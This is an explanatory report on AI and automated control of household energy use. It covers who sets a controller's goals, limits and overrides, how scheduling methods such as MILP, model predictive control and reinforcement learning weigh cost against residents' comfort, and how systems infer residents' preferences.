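# AI control of household and city energy use: who decides, and how residents' preferences are kept in the decision

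## What the systems control and who takes part in each decision

Automated household energy control uses software to decide when the devices in a home draw electricity or heat, and how much. The oldest form is a timer on a boiler. Newer forms follow electricity prices and weather forecasts, learn from past use when people are likely to be at home, or take commands from a company over the internet. In this report, a controller is the software that decides when and how hard a device runs, whether it sits in the home or on a company's servers. A home energy management system (HEMS) is a controller that coordinates several devices in one home, such as a car charger, a hot-water tank and a heat pump (an electric machine that heats a building with warmth drawn from the outside air or the ground). Automated systems use artificial intelligence mostly for forecasting and learning. Some recent ones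 add a language-model agent, a program built on a large language model that reads requests in plain words and acts on them through software tools.

### Uses that can move and uses that cannot

Suppose a driver plugs in a car at six in the evening and needs it at seven the next morning. If the charge takes two hours, a controller can pick any two of the thirteen hours, and the driver will not notice which. A controller cannot delay a kettle or a reading lamp this way, because people need them to work as soon as they switch them on.

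*Multiobjective Model Predictive Control for Residential Demand Response Management Under Uncertainty* (2026) sorts the six appliances of a model home into three types. Three appliances are inflexible and run at fixed hours. One is shiftable, as a dishwasher might be. It draws 0.7 kilowatts (kW) and may run at any time between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. Two are power-flexible, meaning the controller can turn them down as well as shift when they run. One of these can run at any power from 0.2 to 0.8 kW.

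The large household loads that can be shifted in time all store energy. *Explicit Reward Mechanisms for Local Flexibility in Renewable Energy Communities* (2026) identifies electric cars, water boilers and heat pumps as the main flexible devices in a home, and models each as a battery. The charge level is the actual battery charge for the car, the water temperature for the boiler, and the indoor air temperature for the heat pump. Water and air can serve as stores because some people are comfortable across a range of temperatures. If a resident insists on one exact temperature, very little storage is available.

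How long a home can go without heating follows from a simple energy balance, which *Bidding Aggregated Flexibility in European Electricity Auctions* (2025) applies to each building it models:

C × (rate of change of indoor temperature) = heat supplied − heat lost

C is the building's thermal capacitance, the amount of heat that raises its temperature by one degree. For illustration, suppose a solid, well-insulated house has a C of 10 kilowatt-hours per degree and loses 3 kW on a winter evening. With the heat pump off from four until seven, it cools by a little under 1 °C, which the household may not notice. A light, draughty house with a C of 4 and a loss of 6 kW cools by about 4 °C over the same three hours, enough for the household to feel cold. Warming the house beforehand helps but uses extra energy, because a warmer house loses heat faster.

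Heating is therefore an intermediate case. In *REMIND-PyPSA-Eur* (2025), a model of the European power system, unshifted heating peaks in the morning and evening, when electricity is usually expensive. When the model can shift heating, it moves as much as possible to the middle of the day, but a substantial part stays at night. Car charging can be shifted more freely. Water heating can also be matched more closely to solar output. *Enhancing Collective Self-Consumption through Water Storage Heater Flexibility* (2026) calculates the savings when households that share solar panels heat their tanks during hours of surplus solar power. One member's bill falls by 25% without the change in heating times and by more than 30% with it. This is close to a best case, because the calculation assumes that nearly all the flexible heating can move to sunny hours.

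Moving a load is also different from cutting it. *Grid-Edge Energy-Flexible Technologies* (2025) distinguishes load shifting (the same use at another hour), load reduction (a temporary drop to a lower level), load removal (a complete shutdown) and reversed flow, in which a car returns stored electricity to the grid. Companies tend to sell all four as "flexibility", although a resident loses nothing when the washing finishes at three in the morning but loses comfort when the bedroom stays hot all evening.

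### Why grid operators want demand to move

A grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. With coal or gas, operators can do most of the matching by burning more fuel when people come home and switch things on. Wind and sunshine do not follow the evening peak, so it becomes valuable to move some of the demand to where the supply is. Sometimes this means using more electricity. In Britain, wind farms are paid to switch off when the lines cannot carry their power to where it is needed, according to the *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), the British energy ministry. A thousand hot-water tanks on the wind farms' side of the bottleneck could take some of that power.

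Electric cars and electric heating make the problem worse because they add demand, much of it at the peak. McIlvennie (2024), in *Agency and Justice in the Smart Home*, cites a projection by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, that peak demand could grow by about 12%, or 91 gigawatts (GW), within ten years. Grid companies build wires and power stations to meet the peak, and customers pay for them. Some planners already count on moving part of the peak demand to other hours. McIlvennie reports that transmission planners in Vermont assume 75% of all electric-car demand will be controllable in peak hours.

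Demand response means lowering or moving electricity use in response to prices or the needs of the grid. There are two main ways to bring it about. A supplier can offer a dynamic tariff, an electricity price that changes by the hour or half-hour, and leave the household or its controller to respond. Or a company can call an event, a period of a few hours in which it asks for or imposes lower use.

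DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) estimates that a household can save £330 a year from smart charging at home, and more than £250 from a smart tariff with flexible use of a heat pump. The heat-pump figure assumes that the pump never runs at peak times, which is feasible in the well-insulated house above but not in the draughty one. Citizens Advice's *Response to DESNZ consultation on draft load control licence conditions and regulations* nevertheless supports automation on behalf of consumers, arguing that software can help them benefit without giving up comfort or shifting their use by hand.

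### The parties

Most homes have several residents, and they disagree about the thermostat. Hargreaves, Hauxwell-Baldwin and colleagues, in *Smart homes, control and energy management*, studied four of the twenty homes in a trial in Loughborough, England, where the project had installed remotely controllable plugs and radiator thermostats. They point out that people at home also care about controlling things other than appliances, such as security, hectic schedules and, as parents and carers, one another. An app that gives one adult control of every radiator changes the relationships between the people in the house, whether or not it lowers the bill.

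The maker of the device or software influences every later decision, usually without anyone noticing, because it chooses which settings exist and the default that applies if the resident does nothing.

The energy supplier sells the electricity and sets the tariff. In Britain, DESNZ reports that more than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement by mid-June 2026. This exposes suppliers more directly to the cost of electricity at the time their customers use it, which gives them good reason to offer prices that vary over time and to seek control over car charging. In much of the United States, a single utility both sells power and runs the local wires.

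An aggregator pools many homes' devices and sells their combined response to the grid. A pool run as if it were one power station is called a virtual power plant. Load control means that a supplier, utility or aggregator remotely adjusts a device in someone's home. The company that sends the signal may not be the one the household signed up with. British draft legislation separates these two roles, though Mondaq's *Upcoming Introduction Of Load Control Regulation* expects many firms to fill both.

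Behind these companies stands the grid operator. It keeps the system in balance and buys flexibility, and it rarely deals with a household directly.

Landlords and cities often choose the equipment. DESNZ plans to require private landlords to bring their properties up to a set energy rating by October 2030. Landlords can meet part of the requirement with a good score for "smart readiness", which covers how well a home can manage its energy flexibly. A landlord could therefore install a controller to meet the requirement even if the tenant never asked for one. A city may provide public charge points, or own or plan a heat network, which pipes hot water from a central plant to many buildings.

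### The present scale

The largest capacity figures come from American companies. Everyday Electric (2026), formerly Renew Home, said on 6 October that it coordinates more than 6 GW across thermostats, cars, solar panels and storage. In June, it joined the battery and solar company Sunrun (2026) and the car and battery maker Tesla in offering more than 16 GW to utilities and operators of large data centres. According to the announcement, Renew Home's share included more than 8 million thermostats and other devices, and it had more than 6 million connected households. Six gigawatts across six million homes is about 1 kW each, roughly the power of one small electric heater, so the 6 GW figure is plausible.

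It is still a claim by firms with capacity to sell about what the devices could do if called on. Roberts (2026), in *Let's dig a little deeper into virtual power plants (VPPs)*, describes most American virtual power plants as emergency resources that grid operators call on when something unexpected happens, and rarely use daily like an ordinary power station. A single programme is also much smaller than the national totals suggest. *Your home could help run data centers. How virtual power plants work* reports that one Arizona utility's thermostat programme can free up 160 megawatts (0.16 GW) in summer. Britain officially aims to have 10 to 12 GW of all such flexibility by 2030.

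### Five questions about any arrangement

*Who Controls Energy in the Smart Home?* (McIlvennie, Koliba and Pritoni, 2020) classifies smart homes by how automatic the control is and by whether it serves the individual resident or the grid. It also notes that the technology has no goals of its own and acts within preferences and limits set by residents or companies. People and firms therefore make the decisions, even when the control is fully automatic. The paper's two scales leave out a lot, though. For example, two programmes can be equally automatic and serve the grid equally, while only one lets the resident cancel. Five narrower questions capture such differences.

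Someone has to set the controller's goal, which might be the lowest bill, the lowest emissions or the lowest use at six o'clock. If the controller trades comfort against money, somebody has also chosen the comfort weight, which is the amount of money it treats as equal to one unit of discomfort. The goal may benefit people outside the household. For example, Sunrun and its partners offer to turn down household demand so that data centres can keep running through the peak.

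A hard limit is a condition the controller may not break, no matter how much breaking it would save, such as keeping a bedroom at or above 18 °C or having a car fully charged by seven. A hard limit can protect residents well even if they have no say over the controller's goal, provided they chose the limit.

A person can start an action by pressing a button, a program by reacting to a price, and a company by sending a command. A company can also ask customers to act themselves. OhmConnect, an American firm that McIlvennie and colleagues describe, pays customers who cut their own energy use during a peak hour.

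A resident overrides the system by cancelling an automatic action. This may take one turn of a dial or a telephone call during office hours, and the right to override is much harder to use when it requires a call.

Without access to a record of what the system did, a resident who wakes up cold cannot tell whether the cause was the weather, a fault or the electricity company.

The table applies the questions to four common arrangements. The set-point in the third row is the temperature a thermostat is set to hold. Contracts vary, so the entries describe typical cases.

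| Arrangement | Sets the goal | Sets the limits | Starts an action | Can stop it | Can see what was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer set by the resident | Resident | Resident | Timer, at the hours the resident chose | Resident | Resident, at the device |
| HEMS that follows a dynamic tariff | Resident, from the options the maker offers | Resident, within the maker's settings | HEMS, in response to prices | Resident | Resident, through an app; often the maker; the supplier sees the home's total use |
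| Thermostat adjusted by a utility | Utility or aggregator | Programme terms, with any bounds the resident may add | Utility or aggregator | The company; the resident too, where the programme allows an override | The company; the resident sees the changed set-point and any notice |
| City heat network | Network operator, often under city policy | Operator for the water supply, landlord for the building, resident for the radiators | Operator for the supply, resident at the radiator | Operator; the resident can only turn the heating down or off | Operator; the resident sees a meter or a bill |

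The override in the third row may not give residents much say. McIlvennie and colleagues give the example of Rush Hour Rewards, a programme by the thermostat maker Nest and several American utilities that adjusts home thermostats automatically at times of peak demand. Customers can change the temperature back, but the programme helps the grid only if, on average, they don't. The company therefore has to offer the override, since few people would enrol without it, but needs most people not to use it. They may leave it alone because they are comfortable or because they never noticed. The grid benefits either way, but the reason matters a great deal in judging whether their preferences had any part in the decision.

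A home can also fit two rows at once. A car charger may follow a dynamic tariff through the household's HEMS while an aggregator sells the charger's flexibility to the grid, and the two may give it opposite instructions at the same time. Companies already face a similar conflict with one another. A working group of the British government and Ofgem, the energy regulator, lists duplicate claims over the same device or meter among the problems that DESNZ says need early attention.

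## How a controller schedules a home, and where preferences enter the calculation

A controller uses prices, temperatures and residents' preferences to set the dishwasher's start time or adjust the heat pump. Four types of method are common: fixed rules, mixed-integer linear programming, model predictive control and reinforcement learning. They differ in how far ahead they plan, how much information about the house they require, where they can include residents' preferences, and how easily someone can find those preferences afterwards.

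### Fixed rules

A fixed rule links a condition to an action. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below the set-point, and a timer starts the car charger at midnight. The input is a time or a temperature, the calculation is a single comparison, and the output is on or off. Residents can read such a rule and correct it, for example by setting the heating timer to six if they want the bathroom warm by seven.

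Rules do badly when prices follow a different pattern each day. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) compared three of them over one week of past prices from Agile, a tariff from the British supplier Octopus whose price changes every half-hour. The simulated home ran a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger daily. Starting everything immediately cost £72.13 for the week, and a midnight timer cost £51.27. Starting each appliance in the cheapest half-hour cost £55.33, more than the timer, because the car charges for six hours and the cheapest half-hour can come just before several expensive ones. The best possible schedule cost £24.10. Most homes could not save this much, because the simulated car takes 44 kWh a day, enough for well over a hundred miles of driving.

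A program can also write the rules. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) presents TreeC, a machine-learning method that searches for a good set of if-then rules and writes them as a decision tree that a person can follow.

### Planning a whole day at once

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) compares all the permitted schedules together. "Mixed-integer" means that some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 1 if an appliance starts and 0 if it does not, while others, such as the energy bought, can take any value. "Linear" means that the formulas only add quantities and multiply them by fixed numbers. Standard software called a solver can then find the cheapest schedule and prove that no cheaper one exists.

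Jonah and colleagues divide the day into 48 half-hour slots and give each appliance *a* a start variable for each slot *t*:

x(a, t) = 1 if appliance a starts in slot t, and 0 otherwise

The washing machine draws 2 kW for four slots, the dishwasher 1.8 kW for three, and the car charger 7.4 kW for twelve. Once the solver has picked the starts, the appliances' load in every slot follows. It adds the home's other electricity use and subtracts the forecast solar output. The home buys any shortfall from the grid and sells any surplus at 5p per kWh. The solver looks for the starts that minimise the net cost:

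net cost = sum over the 48 slots of [import price × energy bought − 5p × energy sold]

It must also respect these constraints:

- Each appliance starts exactly once.
- No appliance starts after its latest permitted time, or too late to finish within the day.
- An appliance with a deadline finishes before it, with a safety margin if one applies.
- The appliances running at any moment together draw no more than the power cap.

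Suppose the cap is 9 kW and the car must be ready at seven. Charging takes six hours, so it has to start by one in the morning. Neither of the other machines can run while the car charges, because even the dishwasher would bring the total to 9.2 kW. The solver must schedule them before or after the charge, even if the car takes the cheapest hours of the night. It can work out a day's schedule in under a second.

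The solver minimises the formula as written, including any mistakes in it. On some days the import price falls below the 5p that the home earns for exports. Under the formula, the home would then profit from buying and selling at the same moment, which is physically meaningless, so Jonah and colleagues added a constraint to forbid it. The solver also ignores any preference that the formula leaves out, and Jonah and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not fully capture comfort, noise, habit or trust. If the cheapest time to run the washing machine is three in the morning, the solver will schedule it then, even if the machine is under a bedroom. A resident can prevent this by barring all starts between ten at night and seven in the morning, but only if the maker has provided such a setting and the resident knows about it.

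Habit is easy to leave out of the objective because ignoring it doesn't raise the calculated cost. *EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a scheduler that chooses at random between start times of equal cost, so that it doesn't add a preference that isn't in the objective. If a family always runs the dishwasher after dinner, this scheduler could move it to another time even when keeping the routine would cost no more.

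### Putting a price on discomfort

Heating does not fit a start variable, because it can run at many levels and its result is a temperature. The controller has to predict that temperature from the building's energy balance, and the objective needs a second term:

total cost = net cost + w × discomfort

Discomfort is measured here in degree-hours. A room that is one degree below the preferred temperature for one hour adds one degree-hour. The comfort weight, *w*, is the price of one degree-hour in pence.

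Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller can move 2 kWh of heating from the evening peak to a later time when electricity is 25p per kWh cheaper. The move saves 50p but leaves the room 1 °C cooler for two hours, which is two degree-hours. The controller makes the move if the comfort weight is below 25p per degree-hour, because the discomfort then counts as less than 50p. With a maker's default of 10p, the discomfort counts as 20p, so the controller lets the room cool. A resident whose own weight is 40p would have put the discomfort at 80p and refused.

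The software in this example works correctly, but it was given the wrong weight for the resident's comfort, and the only visible result is a slightly lower bill. Few residents could state this weight in pence per degree-hour, so some systems try to estimate it from how people use the thermostat.

A preference can also enter the calculation as a hard limit, or be left out. The difference is clearest when prices spike. Suppose the room starts at 20 °C and the peak price one evening is so high that the same move saves £2.

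| How the preference enters | When the move saves 50p | When the move saves £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit of 19.5 °C, no weight | Cools to 19.5 °C and stops | Cools to 19.5 °C and stops |
| Comfort weight of 40p | Stays at 20 °C (80p is more than 50p) | Cools to 19 °C (80p is less than £2) |
| Comfort weight of 10p | Cools to 19 °C | Cools to 19 °C |
| Not at all | Cools to 19 °C, and would do so to save a penny | Cools to 19 °C |

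A comfort weight sets how much money the controller will spend to avoid discomfort, so if electricity becomes expensive enough, the controller will let the home become less comfortable. That is often what residents want. Many people who would refuse to be cold to save 50p would put on a jumper to save £2. But some needs stay the same when electricity becomes expensive, such as warmth for a newborn or for someone whose illness gets worse in the cold, and these should be hard limits instead of weights. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, describes a design that handles indoor air quality in this way. A separate constraint guarantees ventilation whatever the controller has learned, while the controller may economise on other things.

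The schedule also depends on how the discomfort term grows with each degree. If every degree adds the same penalty, a price spike that justifies the first degree of cooling tends to justify the third as well. *Sensitivity Analysis of Occupant Preferences on Energy Usage in Residential Buildings* (Pattawi, Munankarmi and colleagues, 2021) uses a controller that squares the departure from a comfortable range, so being three degrees outside it counts nine times as much as being one degree outside. The paper cites a survey in which people's discomfort grew in roughly that way.

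A hard limit used alone has a different weakness. The controller treats every permitted temperature as equally good. In one simulated house, the rules that Ruddick's method learned kept the room just above the bottom of the comfort range throughout the occupied hours of the week shown. A resident who enters 18 °C, meaning "never colder than this, even in an emergency", may find the living room at 18 °C every evening. It is safer to set both a preferred temperature with a weight attached and a hard limit some way below it.

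Hard limits can also conflict with one another. On a very cold night, heating and hot water may together need more power than the cap allows, so no schedule satisfies every constraint and the solver returns none. *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024) describes this problem in an occupied house whose total current was supposed to stay below 100 amperes. Treating the cap as a hard limit often left the program without a solution, so the researchers replaced it with a penalty of $1 million per ampere above the cap, high enough to outweigh almost every other goal.

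The planning program had a hard minimum of 18.5 °C for the indoor temperature. But another program, which ran every 30 seconds, could lower the heating set-point whenever the electrical current rose too high, without checking this minimum. A resident's hard limit is guaranteed only if every program that controls the thermostat applies it.

### Replanning as conditions change

A plan made once for the whole day goes wrong when guests arrive or the weather changes unexpectedly. Model predictive control (MPC) deals with this by planning repeatedly. The controller measures the indoor temperature and collects forecasts of weather and prices. It predicts how different heating schedules would affect the house over the coming hours and chooses the one with the lowest combined total of energy cost and discomfort. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then measures again and replans. Each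 round's calculation may be a MILP. The controller in the electrical-panel study solves one with about 19,000 unknowns every five minutes, planning 12 hours ahead.

MPC depends on a good model of the house and good data. In Ruddick's experiment on real equipment, it performed worse than in simulation because the live input data were not reliable enough. TreeC also performed worse because its training data did not represent real conditions well. The thesis finds that automated control reduces costs in electrified Belgian homes, especially poorly insulated ones, but that on average the savings do not yet justify the cost and effort of installing it.

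The comfort weight in MPC is an explicit number, and residents can be left uncomfortable if engineers set it too low. The electrical-panel study initially priced discomfort from cool tap water at zero. The controller then kept the tank at a low temperature most of the time and heated it only when it expected someone to use hot water soon. Those forecasts were often wrong, and residents' comfort was unsatisfactory in cold weather. The controller already had to keep the tank at 43 °C or above, but showers could still be disappointing within that limit. The researchers raised the price to $6 per degree-hour, and to $12 during two daily preheating periods.

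Some controllers reset the weight automatically. The one in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) tries a range of weights on discomfort every 12 hours and picks the lowest at which a standard comfort formula predicts that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied. It then multiplies this weight by 1.1 during the day and by 0.2 at night, so a degree-hour of discomfort at night counts for less than a fifth as much as one during the day. This suited the residents of that house, who had chosen cooler nights, but the same multipliers would be wrong for a night-shift nurse who sleeps through the day.

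The weights can also shift in the grid's favour. In the MPC program that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, the weight on residents' discomfort falls from 0.45 at ordinary times to 0.40 during an event, when a company wants residents to use less energy. The weight on the grid's target rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

### Reinforcement learning and its reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation, such as the time, the price and the indoor and outdoor temperatures. It then takes an action, and a formula returns a number called the reward. Over many repetitions the program adjusts its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Many versions of RL need no hand-built model of the house, but they need a lot of training. Wu and colleagues trained their program for ten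 million ten-minute steps, or about 190 years of simulated household life.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a typical reward. Leaving out two scaling constants, the paper's formula is:

reward = − ω × heating and cooling power − (1 − ω) × degrees outside the range 20–26 °C

This is the same trade-off as before, with the ratio of (1 − ω) to ω as the comfort weight. Raising ω makes energy count for more and comfort for less. The formula doesn't distinguish between a resident who likes 25 °C and one who likes 20 °C, because it applies no penalty between 20 and 26 °C.

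The trade-off is harder to find in a trained RL policy than in an MPC program. An engineer can change the comfort weight in an MPC program, and the next plan will reflect it. In RL, the weight usually has its effect during training, and the finished policy is typically a neural network with many thousands of numbers, none of which is the comfort weight. A resident who wants a different balance generally needs a policy trained for it, unless the developers trained a single policy to cover many weights.

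Developers therefore make much of the decision when they choose the training defaults. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) reports default weights of 0.2 for comfort, 0.4 for energy and 0.4 for carbon in one simulated building. Lower energy use usually means lower emissions, so four-fifths of the total weight tends to favor using less energy. The trained program still had no comfort violations, so a low comfort weight need not produce a cold building. However, conditions counted as a violation only while the building was treated as occupied.

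A single default is also unlikely to suit many homes. The energy term depends on the size of the building and its equipment, so the same weights produce a different trade-off in each home. *Building2Building* (2026) says it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to express the same trade-off across thousands of buildings with one set of weights, and rescales the terms for each building instead. *PIRS* (2026) cites a survey finding that reward formulas rarely transfer between climates or building types. A manufacturer that ships the same reward to a million homes may unintentionally keep some warm and others chilly.

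An RL program receives no penalty for neglecting something its reward omits. Wu and colleagues' program is penalized for uncomfortable temperatures only between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., so an overheated bedroom at 3 a.m. adds no penalty. The program receives a comfort weight for each household as an input, but the reward penalizes every household the same amount per degree outside its comfort range, so training does little to make the program use that input.

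Another of their controllers, which combines rules with MILP, leaves temperature out of its objective for air conditioning. The objective includes only the cost of electricity and a very large penalty for running the air conditioning during an event. Language models playing the residents scored the results out of five. A price-conscious commuter who came home halfway through the event gave this controller 4.40, its best score, while a comfort-minded resident who was at home throughout gave it 2.66. These opinions are simulated, but the pattern is plausible, since leaving out temperature matters most to someone who is home for the whole event.

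Noise, habit and health are harder to include in the reward than temperature, because a reward can contain only what a sensor measures or a person enters. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* leaves out humidity and air movement because its test system had no sensors for them. No thermostat measures whether a neighbour can hear the washing machine or whether someone in the house has asthma. More training cannot correct the omission, because training only improves the program's score on the reward it already has. Someone has to add the missing term to the reward or place a hard limit outside the learned policy.

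Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both methods in the same occupied house in Indiana, each for about a month and in different winters. After correction for the weather, MPC used 18.1% less heat-pump energy than an ordinary thermostat and RL used 20.9% less. The margins of error were wide, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C with the ordinary thermostat, 19.1 °C with MPC and 18.3 °C with RL, while the residents' chosen schedule averaged 19.5 °C. Correcting for indoor temperature as well reduced the savings to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL, so more than half of the RL saving appears to have come from keeping the house colder.

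The RL program had a comfort weight of $3 per degree-hour. At the local price of 15 cents per kWh, $3 buys 20 kWh, many times what it takes to keep that house one degree warmer for an hour. A controller acting directly on that weight would almost never have let the rooms cool. But the stated weight only guided the gradual adjustment of a separate internal weight, which began near zero and was still rising when the trial ended, so the stated weight did not determine how warm the residents were. The residents reported discomfort three times during the RL month. On two of those occasions, the room was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour.

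### How far preferences change energy use

Pattawi and colleagues simulated one all-electric house in Colorado under six rankings of four objectives: cost, carbon, air-temperature comfort and water-temperature comfort. A fixed scale converts the resident's ranking into weights of 0.418, 0.299, 0.191 and 0.092. In a winter week, the house used 335 kWh without a home energy management system (HEMS). With one, it used 3% to 21% less depending only on the ranking, a difference of about 60 kWh between the smallest and largest savings. Discomfort ranged from 0.78 to 6.47 degree-hours.

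These are simulated results for one house without solar panels. In a year-long run of the same house with a large solar array, the pattern was much less regular, and one of the comfort-first rankings did worse on every measure than having no HEMS.

The six winter results fall into three pairs once one adds together the weights on cost and carbon:

| Combined weight on cost and carbon | Energy saved | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
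|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 3–4% | 0.78–0.88 |
| 0.51 | 8–10% | 2.33–3.10 |
| 0.72 | 20–21% | 5.95–6.47 |

Electricity in this simulation was usually most expensive when it was most polluting, so cutting cost and cutting carbon were practically the same goal. Two rankings put cost first, but one saved 8% of the energy and the other 20%, because the second also placed carbon above comfort. A resident who ranks cost first and carbon second may consider comfort a close third, but the scale gives comfort, for air and water together, 28% of the weight.

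The warmest and coolest of the six outcomes differ by about $5 in savings over the week and 5.7 degree-hours of discomfort, so the household saves roughly 90 cents for each extra degree-hour it accepts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the resident's comfort weight, which a ranking does not show.

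## How systems learn what residents want

A system can estimate a resident's comfort weight by asking her or by inferring it from how she uses the thermostat. Inferring it saves her the time of answering questions, but the same behaviour can have several causes, and a system that assumes the wrong one will learn the wrong preference.

### Asking residents

Wu and colleagues' home agent starts with a four-item questionnaire. It turns the answers into rules about comfort, the household's calendar, which tasks can be rescheduled, how far the household trusts automation, and how much it cares about prices or the grid.

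Asking residents can reveal priorities that usage records miss. Uhlenhuth's *Midwest researchers aim to make home energy management systems even smarter* reports a survey in which 1,500 Americans ranked computers, mobile phones, air conditioners and refrigerators as their most important appliances. Lights and televisions barely made the list, although people use them often. A controller that ranked appliances by hours of use might keep the television on during a shortage and cut off the phone charger.

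Residents can also rate the result. *Machine-Learning-Based Home Energy Management Framework Via Residents’ Feedback* (Ebrahimi, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) proposes a controller that residents score from 0% to 100% at the end of each day. The controller tries different comfort weights and uses the scores to train a small neural network, which estimates the weight that would earn 100%. In the paper's test, the estimate reached 0.051 after 8 days for a user whose true weight was 0.05, and 0.689 after 20 days for one whose true weight was 0.7.

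Both users were simulated, though, with a formula that scored the controller at 100% minus the gap between its weight and the true one. A weight of 0.3 would therefore score 75% with the first user. Anyone who knew the formula could work out the true weight from two scores. A real resident's score also depends on the weather, the bill and what sort of day she had, so learning her weight would probably take longer.

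*Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) uses an easier question: would you prefer the room warmer or cooler, or are you satisfied? The method assumes that satisfaction rises to a single peak as a room warms and then falls. An answer of "prefer warmer" at 20 °C therefore suggests that the peak lies above 20 °C, and further answers narrow down where it is. The method finds the best temperature but doesn't measure how much a resident minds being away from it.

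A choice between two options can reveal the price a resident puts on comfort. Most people could say whether they would accept a living room 1 °C cooler for two hours to save 50p. A yes suggests a comfort weight below 25p per degree-hour, and a no suggests a higher one.

### Updating an estimate of the comfort weight

Bayesian updating turns such answers into an estimate. The system lists possible weights and gives each a probability. After every answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that weight would have answered that way, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

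In this invented example, a resident's weight is 10p, 30p or 50p, and the system starts by treating all three as equally likely. It assumes that people answer in line with their weight 80% of the time, since they sometimes misread the question or are dressed more warmly than usual. The resident refuses the 50p offer. Someone with a weight of 10p would refuse it 20% of the time, and someone with either of the higher weights would refuse it 80% of the time. Multiplying one-third by these chances gives 0.067, 0.267 and 0.267, which rescale to 11%, 44% and 44%. The table continues with two more offers.

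| Saving offered for 1 °C cooler for two hours | Her answer | Weight is 10p | Weight is 30p | Weight is 50p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50p | Refuses | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 80p | Accepts | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 50p, a week later | Accepts | 44% | 44% | 11% |

After two answers, a weight of 30p looks likely. The third answer contradicts the first, so the estimate spreads out again. Its average is now about 23p, and a controller that used only the average would cool the room the next time it could save 50p. But the estimate also gives a slightly better than even chance that her weight is 30p or more, in which case she would rather pay. The expected gain from cooling the room is only about 3p, so the controller would do better to ask again or leave the heating alone.

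### Inferring preferences from behaviour

The Nest thermostat learns mainly by observing the household. According to the Behavioural Insights Team (2017), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, it learns when people are at home, what temperatures they prefer, and how the house and its heating system perform. Kiplinger's *A Smarter Way to Heat and Cool Your Home* gives the starting temperatures as 68 °F (20 °C) for heating and 76 °F (24 °C) for cooling, which the resident then adjusts over the first few days.

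*CityLearn v2* (2024), which presents a simulator for groups of buildings, describes a way to learn from many homes' thermostat records. It groups homes with similar set-points, estimates how likely each group is to override the schedule, and then estimates by how many degrees. It generally treats an override as a sign of discomfort. It is much riskier to also assume that residents are comfortable when they don't override the schedule.

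Inverse reinforcement learning is used to estimate the whole reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the inverse method to smart-meter records from Italian households for May to July of 2021, 2022 and 2023. They sorted the households into 11 groups of roughly 3,100 to 24,100 users and analysed a few in detail. For each group, a program generates imitation records and a neural network learns to tell them from the real ones. The two are trained against each other until the imitations look realistic, and part of the network's scoring formula then serves as the estimated reward.

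Several rewards can explain the same records, so Cofler and colleagues don't treat the reward they infer as a direct measure of what households want. The method also assumes that people already act in the best way for their reward, which isn't true of someone who has never worked out how to set the timer.

The records may come from software rather than residents. *HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train a home controller without a hand-written reward. The controller imitates the decisions of a model predictive control program, so it inherits whatever that program's designers assumed about comfort.

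### Why behaviour can mislead

A resident who leaves the thermostat alone may like the temperature, but may also be out, asleep, busy, or unable to find the right menu. Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, examined records from 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California from 2017 to 2025. In 63.4% of the homes, residents used only the factory's Home, Sleep and Away schedules, with little difference in temperature between the three. Their set-points did not drift over the years or change detectably in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Méndez and colleagues suggest several explanations, including satisfaction and a complicated interface, but say they cannot tell from their data which ones apply.

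The estimated comfort weight depends heavily on which explanation the system assumes for the lack of an override. Suppose the controller in the example above starts afresh and asks the resident nothing. Every evening it cools the room by 1 °C for two hours to save 50p, and it treats each evening without an override as acceptance. After five such evenings, it assigns a probability of more than 99% to a weight of 10p. If it assumes that the resident notices only one evening in four, that probability is 54%. If she doesn't know how to override the controller, the five evenings provide no evidence about the weight.

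Overconfidence also makes a system slow to adapt when someone's needs change. Suppose the resident brings home a newborn and overrides the cooling every evening. The controller that gave 10p a probability of more than 99% still gives it 99% after her first override, and another weight becomes more likely only after the fifth. The controller would adapt faster if it counted old evidence less. But a resident who falls ill may be too unwell to keep correcting the thermostat, so she needs a quick way to tell the system that her circumstances have changed.

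Italy had heatwaves and price rises in 2022, and Cofler and colleagues found that groups of households responded to them in different ways. The highest-use group averaged 0.337 kW in 2021, 0.329 kW in 2022 and 0.285 kW in 2023, and its estimated reward still favoured less cooling in hot weather in 2023 than it had in 2021. The reward cannot show whether these households wanted less cooling or could no longer afford it. In an urban group with intermediate use, the estimated response to heat grew in 2022 and mostly disappeared in 2023, so a profile learned from that group in 2022 would have been out of date by summer 2023.

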